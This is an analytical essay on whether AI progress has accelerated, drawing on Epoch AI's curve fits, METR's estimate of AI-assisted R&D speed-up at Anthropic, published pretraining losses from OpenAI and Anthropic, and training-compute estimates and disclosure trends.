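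The 2024 break is still somewhat open to the objection, because the scale may not be smooth where newer benchmarks take over from older ones. If the newer tests concentrate on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the index gives more weight to what reasoning models do best just as those models arrive. In the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that the index tends to produce straight lines. People write benchmarks in response to the latest models, and developers train models in response to benchmarks, so benchmarks and models could advance together at a steady rate whatever the underlying progress.

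Plotting each company separately would help test for a fault in the scale. Such a fault should make every company's trend bend at the same score, even if the companies reach that score at different times.

### Eight curves and four measures

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested whether progress had accelerated by fitting eight curves to each of four measures and checking which curves best predicted the performance of later models. The measures were the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming.

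| Curve | Form | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two joined at a break | Constant on each side of the break |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Speeds up steadily |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Speeds up |
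| Exponential | a + b·exp(ct) | Speeds up in proportion to past gains |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

Because the time horizon was already on a logarithmic scale, the exponential curve there means something much faster than exponential growth.

Epoch AI prepared each dataset in four ways to check that the result did not depend on the choice of data points. The first version kept only models that beat every earlier model on release. The second kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The third was a daily series that carried the latest record forward until the next one. The fourth was also a daily series, but it joined successive records with straight lines, which prevents a burst of small releases from looking like faster progress.

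Record series have another weakness. More releases can raise the record even if the models do not improve, because a record is the highest of several noisy scores. If ten equally good models have scores with a standard deviation of two points, the best score will on average be about two points higher than with only two such models. This effect is small next to a gain of 14 points a year.

The held-out test used an expanding window. For the ECI, Epoch AI first fitted each curve to models released up to June 2024 and measured its error on the models of the following six months. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and repeated the test. The first cutoff was January 2024 for the time horizon, September 2024 for mathematics and January 2025 for WeirdML. Epoch AI also measured errors over other periods, up to a year ahead, but had decided beforehand to use six months as the main one.

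Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across those three, fitting separate trends to reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. On the fourth measure, WeirdML, a single straight line predicted best. These conclusions held for all four ways of preparing the data.

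The ranking among the faster curves was much less certain. Epoch AI removed one model at a time (or a tenth of the record at a time, for the daily series) and checked whether another curve ranked first. On each of the three measures, several curves that rise faster than a straight line also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. The choice between them greatly affects forecasts. At 14 points a year, the ECI would gain 28 points in the two years after April 2026, while a quadratic curve with the same average slopes before and after September 2024 would gain about 46.

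The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. A forecaster in June 2024 could not have drawn a second line for reasoning models, because none existed. The split can have gained its advantage only at later cutoffs, and only three separate six-month periods fit between September 2024 and April 2026. Because the test windows overlap, they provide less independent evidence than the same number of separate windows would. The three measures also share many models, so their results are not independent confirmations of one another.

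None of Epoch AI's eight curves is an S-curve. Five can speed up gradually, but Epoch AI constrained them so that they could not slow down. Only the two curves made from separate lines could have shown a slowdown. The test is good evidence against a constant pace since 2023, but it can't show how far away a plateau might be.

WeirdML may be an exception because it gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted. It also covers only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, too little to estimate the earlier slope well. With five models spread over a year and a scatter of two points, the standard error of that slope would be about 3 points a year, so even a doubling from 6 to 12 points a year could easily go undetected.

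The three measures that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in areas where answers are harder to check.

### How pooling bends a trend

The combined growth rate of several companies can rise even if each company grows at a constant rate. Todd gives an example from revenue in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI's revenue has grown three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. The combined revenue of frontier companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and has grown at an annualised rate of eightfold in 2026.

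The growth factor of the industry total is the average of the companies' growth factors, weighted by their shares at the start of the year. If one company with a 5% share grows tenfold a year while the rest of the industry grows 3.5-fold, the total grows 3.8-fold in the first year, then 4.3-fold, 5.5-fold and 7.1-fold in the next three. Growth speeds up because the fastest-growing company makes up a larger share of the total each year, whereas in mortality data the earlier deaths of frail people slow the rise of the hazard.

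A frontier trend follows the best model instead of a sum, but it can bend for the same reason. If each company improves at a constant rate, the frontier is the highest of several straight lines and can bend only upwards. For example, if one company gains 6 points a year and another starts 6 points behind but gains 14, the second overtakes after nine months, and the slope of the frontier rises from 6 to 14 points a year.

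*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (November 2026) broke the ECI down by company and found that individual companies had also changed pace. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024 and then led the industry for a while, so the industry's trend was nearly the same as OpenAI's. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup in 2024, but their rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Because they had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up, Anthropic then caught up and took the lead.

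On this reading, each company doubled its pace once, so the frontier isn't moving four times as fast as it was before 2024. A forecaster who saw only the pooled trend could mistake the two separate speedups for a continuing acceleration. But nostalgebraist acknowledges that the data for Anthropic are sparse and noisy, and it is easy to fit a few scattered points with a straight line on either side of a break.

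### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines Anthropic in more detail. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

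The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI, and includes the company's unreleased models. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, below the main 95% interval, so that interval leaves out some of the uncertainty from the choice of analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for this lower estimate. The index may have understated the capabilities of Anthropic's earlier models, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR's overall estimate, about twice the old pace, has a wider range of roughly 1.3 to 3.

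News reports made the finding sound broader. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic develops its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and Bot Mutiny notes that METR considers the link to broader abilities uncertain. Many of Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation, where small score differences produce large differences on the index.

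### A jump or a steeper slope

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the first in a new family of models, was much better than its predecessors. With only a year of data, a one-off jump can look like a lasting change of pace. If capability jumps by J points halfway through a period of T years, a straight line fitted to evenly spaced models in that period will be too steep by 1.5·J/T points per year.

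By dprkay's reading of METR's chart, the recent trend is about 29 points a year, so the earlier one was about 15. A single nine-point jump halfway through a year of steady growth at the earlier rate would raise the slope fitted to that year to nearly 29. A single jump and a lasting change in slope would therefore produce about the same fitted line, but the expected gain over the next year would be about 15 points after the jump and about 29 after the change in slope.

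Mowshowitz accepts that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos and no other change of pace. The internal models are evidence against this, because their scores keep rising quickly after that step. Adding them also raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9.

When dprkay had an AI model redraw METR's chart, a jump at Mythos combined with a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted the data quite well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from using Mythos, raised the figure to 1.69. So there may have been both a jump and a smaller lasting acceleration. dprkay thinks the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

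Some of the internal points add little information. Two of them share dates with public models, and their scores differ from those models' scores by only 1.6 to 1.7 points, or three weeks of progress at the recent pace. dprkay thinks they are other versions of those models. The error bars are also so wide that dprkay does not rule out that the trend is a single straight line and the apparent break is noise.

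### Reinforcement learning or AI assistance

The usual explanation for the 2024 change is that developers began training models to reason with large-scale reinforcement learning. The usual explanation for the later speed-up at Anthropic is that AI now does much of AI research. nostalgebraist asks why the second change needs a different cause from the first. Both changes were sudden and roughly doubled the slope, so Anthropic may have gained from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

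METR attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, perhaps about 80%, though it considers this figure very uncertain. It also thinks other factors probably contributed to the change in late 2025, so nostalgebraist's explanation of how the speed-up began could still be right. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Reinforcement learning could still have produced a late gain, because a company can move compute to it from pretraining without using more in total.

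In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) defends the AI explanation and calculates how much faster software would have to improve for it to hold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Cotra treats capability as the product of training compute and software improvements. If software normally supplies half to two thirds of the growth, it has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace while compute stays on trend.

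Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labour. Making software progress somewhere between two and three times as fast would therefore take four to nine times as much labour. Each new improvement is also harder to find than the last, so Cotra roughly estimates that it would take ten times as much. Anthropic employees informally estimate their own speed-up at around twelve times.

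The agreement between those two numbers is weak evidence that AI caused the doubling. Cotra's calculation assumes that it did, and its result could be several times higher or lower. Only the employees' estimates help test that assumption, and people can easily misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

OpenAI's researchers use models nearly as good as Anthropic's. Grendel1209 (2026) argues in *Grendel1209's Shortform* that they should therefore be getting a similar boost, but that OpenAI's own data show little sign of one. The researchers' use of AI has grown about tenfold since July, and code per contributor has followed the same trend, but the number of experiments per researcher has almost stopped growing.

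This counts somewhat against a tenfold speed-up of research, but the number of experiments is an imperfect measure, because AI assistance could help researchers choose better experiments even if compute limits how many OpenAI can run. How quickly OpenAI's models improve is a better test. If AI assistance drives the second change, OpenAI should have sped up again after 2024, but nostalgebraist sees only one speed-up in OpenAI's ECI scores. If Anthropic was only catching up, its pace should stay at the new rate, whereas compounding help from AI should keep raising it.

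### The evidence Anthropic withheld

Outsiders can't check METR's explanation because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it withheld this information because it could help other developers move faster.

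The redactions make the cause of the speed-up harder to check than its size. Readers can redraw the AECI chart and dispute the slope, as dprkay did, but they have no comparable data for checking the estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the speed-up. Even with full access, METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. dprkay points to an Anthropic researcher who preferred an explanation that the public knows only as a "non-AI factor".

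METR has some protection against selective disclosure. It could say when Anthropic had removed something and whether a conclusion depended on the removed material. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models. It also discloses that one METR team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised redactions.

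Rounding an uncertain estimate can matter as much as withholding it. In August 2026, Anthropic publicly reported that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which was more likely too high than too low, though a true figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

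A factor of two matters because, as Cotra explains, Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up that AI could plausibly have caused. With an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the public benchmark data cannot show whether Anthropic has crossed that threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but judged it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

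## Pretraining loss: three slow years and a sudden drop

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved between early 2023 and the end of 2025, then fell sharply in 2026. The ECI instead shows OpenAI's progress speeding up in 2024, but not in 2026.

### A curve with a floor

Researchers usually describe the loss with a scaling law,

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to many training runs. A larger model shrinks the second term and more data shrink the third. E is the floor, the loss that remains however large N and D become. It can't be zero, because part of any text is unpredictable, such as a name that a programmer chose freely. E is a plateau parameter like the ceiling of a logistic curve, and it is hard to estimate for the same reason, since the training runs lie well short of it.

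Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known estimate in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They fitted the law to more than 400 training runs and used the results to design a model called Chinchilla. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues recovered about 240 of the data points from a figure in the DeepMind paper and refitted the formula.

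| | 2022 fit | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponent for parameters, α | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Exponent for data, β | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Predicted loss at Chinchilla's size | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with 100 times the parameters and data | 1.75 | 1.85 |

At Chinchilla's size the two fits differ by less than 0.04. But the distance from there to the floor is 0.25 in the first fit and 0.16 in the second, so the refit cut the estimated room for improvement by about a third without any new training runs. Besiroglu and colleagues also found the original confidence intervals implausibly narrow, since intervals that tight would have needed more than 600,000 runs. The DeepMind team later traced the problem to a fitting program that had stopped too early.

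The law relates loss to size, so the trend over time depends on how fast compute grows. If training compute grows by the same factor every year and developers divide it evenly between parameters and data, the gap between the loss and the floor shrinks by a constant percentage a year. With the refitted exponents and fivefold annual growth in compute, the gap shrinks by about a quarter a year, so each year's fall is about three quarters of the one before. The loss therefore flattens on a plot against release date, even though pretraining works as well as it always did. For the fall to speed up, either compute has to grow faster or developers have to improve something the formula treats as constant, such as data quality or model design.

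### The stall of 2024

In November 2024, Reuters reported that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, believed the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI had not published any loss figures, so outsiders judged this claim mostly by how good the latest models seemed.

The research firm SemiAnalysis, looking back in 2026, agrees that the frontier rose little beyond GPT-4 in that period, but attributes this mostly to priorities. OpenAI built GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o to make GPT-4 cheaper and faster rather than smarter. At the time, Raschka also rejected the idea of a plateau. He thought pretraining was still improving but was boring, and reinforcement learning got the attention.

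### OpenAI's record

In November 2026, Pachocki published figures for 13 base models, all scored on the same held-out code from OpenAI's codebase. The table combines values from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) and from a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The last column gives scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the capability index.

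| Model | Date | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Nov 2022 | about 0.99 | |
| GPT-4 | Mar 2023 | about 0.91 | |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | Dec 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Feb 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | Apr 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Nov 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Unreleased model | Nov 2026 | 0.732 | |

A loss of 0.91 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of about 40%, as a geometric average over the test set. At a loss of 0.761, that probability is 47%. These losses are far below the Chinchilla floor of 1.8, but that floor applies to DeepMind's mixture of mostly web text and its way of splitting text into tokens. OpenAI's test set has its own floor, which nobody has published.

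thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly the same loss although almost three years separate them. Over that period, OpenAI's progress came almost entirely from later stages of training. Raschka reads the same chart as proof that pretraining never plateaued. Both readings are defensible. The losses of the models OpenAI released did level off, but GPT-4.5, a larger model, had a clearly lower loss than the models on either side of it, so a bigger pretraining run still bought a better base model. OpenAI then went back to bases with a higher loss. GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026, only matched GPT-4.5.

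Fitting a curve with a floor to these losses at the end of 2025 would have put the floor at around 0.9. Within a year, OpenAI had a model with a loss of 0.761. The estimated floor would have reflected the kind of base model OpenAI was then choosing to train, not a limit on how low the loss could go.

The drop is also more impressive the higher the true floor is. Going from o3's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's would take 2.6 times the compute if the floor were zero, 11 times if it were 0.5 and about 95 times if it were 0.65, assuming the refitted exponents and an even split of compute between parameters and data. Better algorithms can substitute for some of that compute, and the exponents for code may differ from those for web text. overfeed.news reports that OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, so the company evidently believes the floor is lower than that. Beyond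 this, the published data provide very little evidence of where the floor is.

### Two lines and a break

METR's analysts, Cotra and Denain, fitted two straight lines that meet at a date chosen to suit the data. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left the unreleased model out of the fit.

At least seven of the 13 models, the first six in the table and GPT-5.2, came before the break. At most six came after it, over nine months, and one of those may be the model the fit left out. There are also fewer separate pretraining runs than models. GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss to three decimal places, as expected if OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o's base model.

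Extending the first line to November 2026 gives a loss of about 0.86, which is about 0.1 higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. At the old rate, OpenAI would have reached 0.761 in 2031.

How much the 2026 drop should have surprised a forecaster depends almost entirely on whether the trend line includes GPT-3.5. A straight line through the six early values in the table forecasts 0.84 for November 2026, with a 95% prediction interval of 0.72 to 0.96, which includes both November models. Without GPT-3.5, the forecast is 0.88 and the interval is 0.81 to 0.95, which excludes both. The interval is much wider with GPT-3.5 because no straight line fits both the fall of 0.08 in the four months between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the fall of less than 0.01 in the two years between GPT-4 and o3. The fit without GPT-3.5 is more sensible here, since a line that misses its first two points badly is a poor guide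 to the scatter around the rest. By that fit, the 2026 drop was a break from the earlier trend.

The same early fall affects METR's ratio. A line through the five values from GPT-4 to o3 has a slope of about 0.009 a year, so the figure of 0.022 averages the steep early fall with the nearly flat period after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

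The slope of the steep line is sensitive to errors in the dates because the line covers only nine months. Most of the dates are release dates, and the delay between the end of pretraining and release can vary by months. If the delay was two months longer for GPT-6.2 Astra than for the models at the start of the segment, the true period would be seven months and the slope would be about 0.20. If it was two months shorter, the slope would be about 0.13. A two-month error would barely change the slope over the three slow years.

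### Backlog, AI assistance or the test itself

The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks METR's post left out the most ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied two years of human research at once, and then scaled up quickly. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and in that time it had accumulated computing power that it had not yet used for a large pretraining run. Greg Brockman, its president, described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw puts five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra, and cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months, which would leave enough time for a scaled-up run. gw does not claim to know that this happened, only that it is the hypothesis to beat.

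The losses fit this account well because they show a stall before the drop, which a backlog requires. The main alternative is that AI systems were by then doing enough of the research to speed it up, as METR believes they now do at Anthropic. The timing fits that explanation less well. A model released in February or March 2026 rests on research from 2025, when AI assistance was much weaker, and the tenfold growth in AI use by OpenAI's researchers, mentioned in the previous section, dates only from July. OpenAI also writes that an avalanche of pretraining advances, like the recent one in mathematics, could conceivably arrive as soon as 2027, which would be an odd forecast if the company thought this had already happened and caused the 2026 drop. AI assistance may still have contributed to the later models.

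The two explanations also imply different trends for 2027. If the drop came from a backlog, it should slow once OpenAI has used up its delayed research and spare compute. Growing help from AI should keep the loss falling at least as fast as it does now. The unreleased model doesn't help decide between them, because its loss is 0.029 below GPT-6.2 Astra's, or about ten weeks of progress at the recent rate, which is a normal lead for a model that isn't out yet.

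A third possibility is that the measurement is wrong. thezvi reports doubts about tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published losses may not account for this. A tokenizer that covers the same text in fewer tokens raises the average loss per token, even if the model predicts the text equally well. If the new one needed 3% fewer tokens, GPT-4's loss of 0.91 would be 0.94 on the new scale, and an improvement of 0.03 would not appear on the chart. That is more than a year's progress at METR's slow rate. This error would make the slow years look slower than they were, but it could not produce the 2026 drop unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

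The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges, but every model predicts the same code, so an unusually hard or easy sample would shift all of their losses in the same direction. The philosopher Toby Ord raises the more serious objection that recent models train more heavily on code. Their loss on code could therefore fall quickly while their predictions of other text improve much less.

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against Ord's objection. He calculated losses for the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models and adjusted them for differences between tokenizers. He used code, web text and miscellaneous text, all more recent than the models' training data. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his results hardly depended on which one he used. However, none of the 19 is an OpenAI model. thezvi doubts that the shape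 of the curve is an artefact but still considers it possible. OpenAI could largely settle the question by publishing the same 13 losses on ordinary prose.

### Anthropic's losses

Anthropic responded two weeks later with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which shows the company's loss curve going back to the first Claude. 机器之心 read the values below from the charts. It puts the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 in September, but Anthropic's announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, dates from November.

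| Model | Date | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 1 | Mar 2023 | 0.313 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Feb 2024 | 0.295 |
| Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet | June 2024 – Feb 2025 | 0.279 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Apr 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Aug 2026 | 0.248 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sept 2026 | 0.243 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Sept or Nov 2026 | 0.237 |
| Unreleased models | Aug, Sept and Nov 2026 | 0.238, 0.231, 0.225 |

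Each company measures loss on its own code, and one codebase may be far more repetitive than the other, so Fable 5.2's lower loss (0.237, against 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra) does not show that Anthropic has the better base model. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) says that only the slopes can be compared. But a different tokenizer or an easier test set would change the slope as well as the level, so it is safest to compare each company's recent pace with its own earlier pace.

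On that comparison, Anthropic's speed-up is modest, although 机器之心 describes a curve that turns sharply downwards in 2026. The loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and from Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2 it fell by about 0.022 a year with the November date or 0.031 with the September one. If the unreleased models are included, the loss has fallen by 0.043 a year since April, about twice the earlier rate.

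Part of that doubling comes from mixing release dates with the dates of unreleased models. The unreleased model from August had almost the same loss as Fable 5.2, which came out either one or three months later. Adding the same delay to the unreleased model from November lowers the rate since April to 0.038 or 0.030 a year, which is still between 1.5 and 2 times the old rate. The table also has a 14-month gap before Mythos Preview, during which the pace could easily have changed.

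Techkoll reports that, according to METR, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR adds that the difference between the companies may arise partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, whereas Anthropic's kept falling. This supports gw's explanation, because both companies had strong AI assistance in 2026, but the drop was larger at the company whose progress had stalled more beforehand.

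### Why the indices did not bend

OpenAI's capability scores did not rise faster in 2026 when its loss dropped, as they should have if a lower loss makes a model more capable. From GPT-4o to o3, the loss stayed the same and the AECI score rose by 22 points in 11 months, or about 24 points a year. From o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, the loss fell by 0.141 and the score rose by 27 points in 19 months, or about 17 points a year. The speed-ups that nostalgebraist found in the ECI, in 2024 for OpenAI and in late 2025 for Anthropic, also came at different times from the break in OpenAI's loss.

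Reinforcement learning explains the first half of this mismatch. Kaplan stresses that it does not affect pretraining loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had practically identical losses, but their AECI scores were 130, 133 and 140. A ranking by loss would also put GPT-4.5 ahead of o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher on the AECI.

It is harder to explain why the index did not speed up once the loss began to fall. In a note of 5 December 2026, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that reasons at length before answering can solve problems that its base model could not solve directly. The ECI and METR's own capability index let models write as much as they need, so both reflect this skill, but the loss does not. The researchers think the balance between lower loss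 and better use of tokens as sources of progress has shifted over time at OpenAI. They present this only as a possible explanation, and METR labels such notes as unfinished work, with less review than its research reports.

Ivanov's data broadly support the view that progress has two sources. Among his open-weight models, the ECI score rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed loss, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The open-weight frontier gained 13.3 points a year, so about half of its progress came from something other than a lower loss.

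For the index to stay on a straight line, though, gains from longer reasoning must have slowed a lot at OpenAI just as gains from pretraining sped up. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, neither of which is a reasoning model, differ by 0.028 in loss and 10 points on the AECI. At that ratio, the fall in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would by itself add 50 points, nearly twice the actual rise. One pair of models is weak evidence for this ratio, and it may well be lower for models that already reason at length. But if it is roughly right, the note's explanation is incomplete, and either the benchmarks miss part of the improvement or the loss on OpenAI's code overstates it.

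Tests that forbid written reasoning would help separate these possibilities, because they remove the second source of progress. If the METR researchers are right, scores on such tests should have improved faster in 2026, as the loss did. In line with this, 机器之心 mentions that OpenAI found its models can do more tasks without a written chain of thought as their loss falls.

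## Training compute and the models that disclose nothing

Outsiders can't easily check whether a bigger training run caused the 2026 drop in OpenAI's loss, because OpenAI no longer discloses what goes into its largest models. Forecasters have to estimate training compute, but they have no estimate for many of the most important recent models.

### How to estimate a training run

The most direct method counts operations. For each token, a model does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make its prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters, which gives the six in the rule of thumb. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion = 3.15 × 10^23 FLOP. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. When a developer reports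 the parameter and token counts, Epoch AI rates the estimate "Confident" (within a factor of 3).

A second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed that the chips reach. OpenAI's ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on V100s, each capable of 125 trillion operations a second. At 30% of peak speed, that comes to 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large runs typically reach 30 to 50% of peak, so guessing this share adds little error. If the numerical precision is unknown, the estimate can be off by a factor of four, so it is classed as "Likely" (within a factor of 10). If the number of chips and the training time are also guesses, the estimate is "Speculative" (within a factor of 31). GPT-4 is in this class because Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports.

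Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. With 16-bit arithmetic at 30 to 50% of peak speed, the low ends of these ranges give about 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends about 7 × 10^26, roughly eight times as much. The database's figure is 2.1 × 10^26.

When even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute it knows, then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the other model's scores. This assumes that the model's developer got about as much capability from each operation as the developers of the known models did. The method would probably have estimated more compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 very likely used less.

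Random errors of this size have little effect on a trend that covers several years and a 10,000-fold rise. But fivefold growth between two models released a year apart is smaller than the margin of error on a single "Likely" estimate.

### Fivefold a year, by one rule

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. A model counts as frontier if it was among the five largest language models by training compute. In July 2026, Epoch AI gave a 90% interval of four- to sixfold growth a year.

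In Epoch AI's September 2025 table of notable models, 42 language models released since the start of 2020 meet the top-five rule. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of their training compute implies that compute grew 4.8-fold a year, close to the published rate. Only four of the 42 came out in 2025.

An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to May 2024, shows how much the rate depends on the rule and the start date.

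| Models included | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | from 2010 | 4.1× | 3.7–4.6 |
| Ten largest at release | from 2010 | 5.3× | 4.9–5.7 |
| Ten largest at release | from about 2018 | 4.2× | 3.6–4.9 |
| All notable language models | from June 2017 | 9.5× | 7.4–12.2 |
| Ten largest language models at release | from mid-2020 | 5.0× | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's five main GPT models | from GPT-1 | 10.9× | 4.0–62.6 |

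The number of models in the top group hardly affects the growth rate since 2010, which stays between 5.15 and 5.44 for groups of 5 to 20. The start date matters more. Language models started far behind game-playing and image systems and caught up around 2020, so a trend line for them that begins in 2017 includes the catching up and would badly overestimate later growth.

Growth in compute at the frontier has also slowed once already. For the ten largest models, a line with a break around 2018 fit better than a single straight line in all 1,000 resampled datasets. Epoch AI left out two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, because they alone made growth look faster before their release and slower after it. Including them lowered the recent growth rate from 4.2 to 3.3. By September 2025, Epoch AI's table listed AlphaGo Zero at only a tenth of the compute of Google's 2016 translation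 system, so the earlier estimate had evidently been wrong. The error distorted the trend because so few other points were near it, just as a false age of 115 can distort an estimate of mortality among the oldest people.

Epoch AI checked its rates by projecting forward from GPT-3. At four- to fivefold growth a year, the largest model of March 2023 would have used 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10^25. The rates came from data that included GPT-4, so this is not a true held-out test. In data from before GPT-3, compute grew 3.2-fold a year for all notable models and 6.9-fold for frontier models. Projecting at those rates gives 0.8 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the GPT-4 estimate but spans a factor of nine after less than three years.

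Training compute grows much more slowly when models are selected by capability rather than size. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best-performing models used less than three times its compute. This implies growth of less than 1.6-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest models. Llama 4 Behemoth, for instance, was very large but did not clearly outperform its smaller rivals.

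### Who is missing

Both direct methods need figures that developers have stopped publishing. Stanford University's AI institute (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that parameter counts, dataset sizes and training durations are no longer available for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers' average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, according to the institute's chapter on responsible AI. The institute calls the whole industry opaque on four topics, including training compute.

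Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but this plateau is unreliable because it comes from non-disclosure. Stanford HAI points out that frontier developers stopped reporting the counts, while estimated training compute kept rising.

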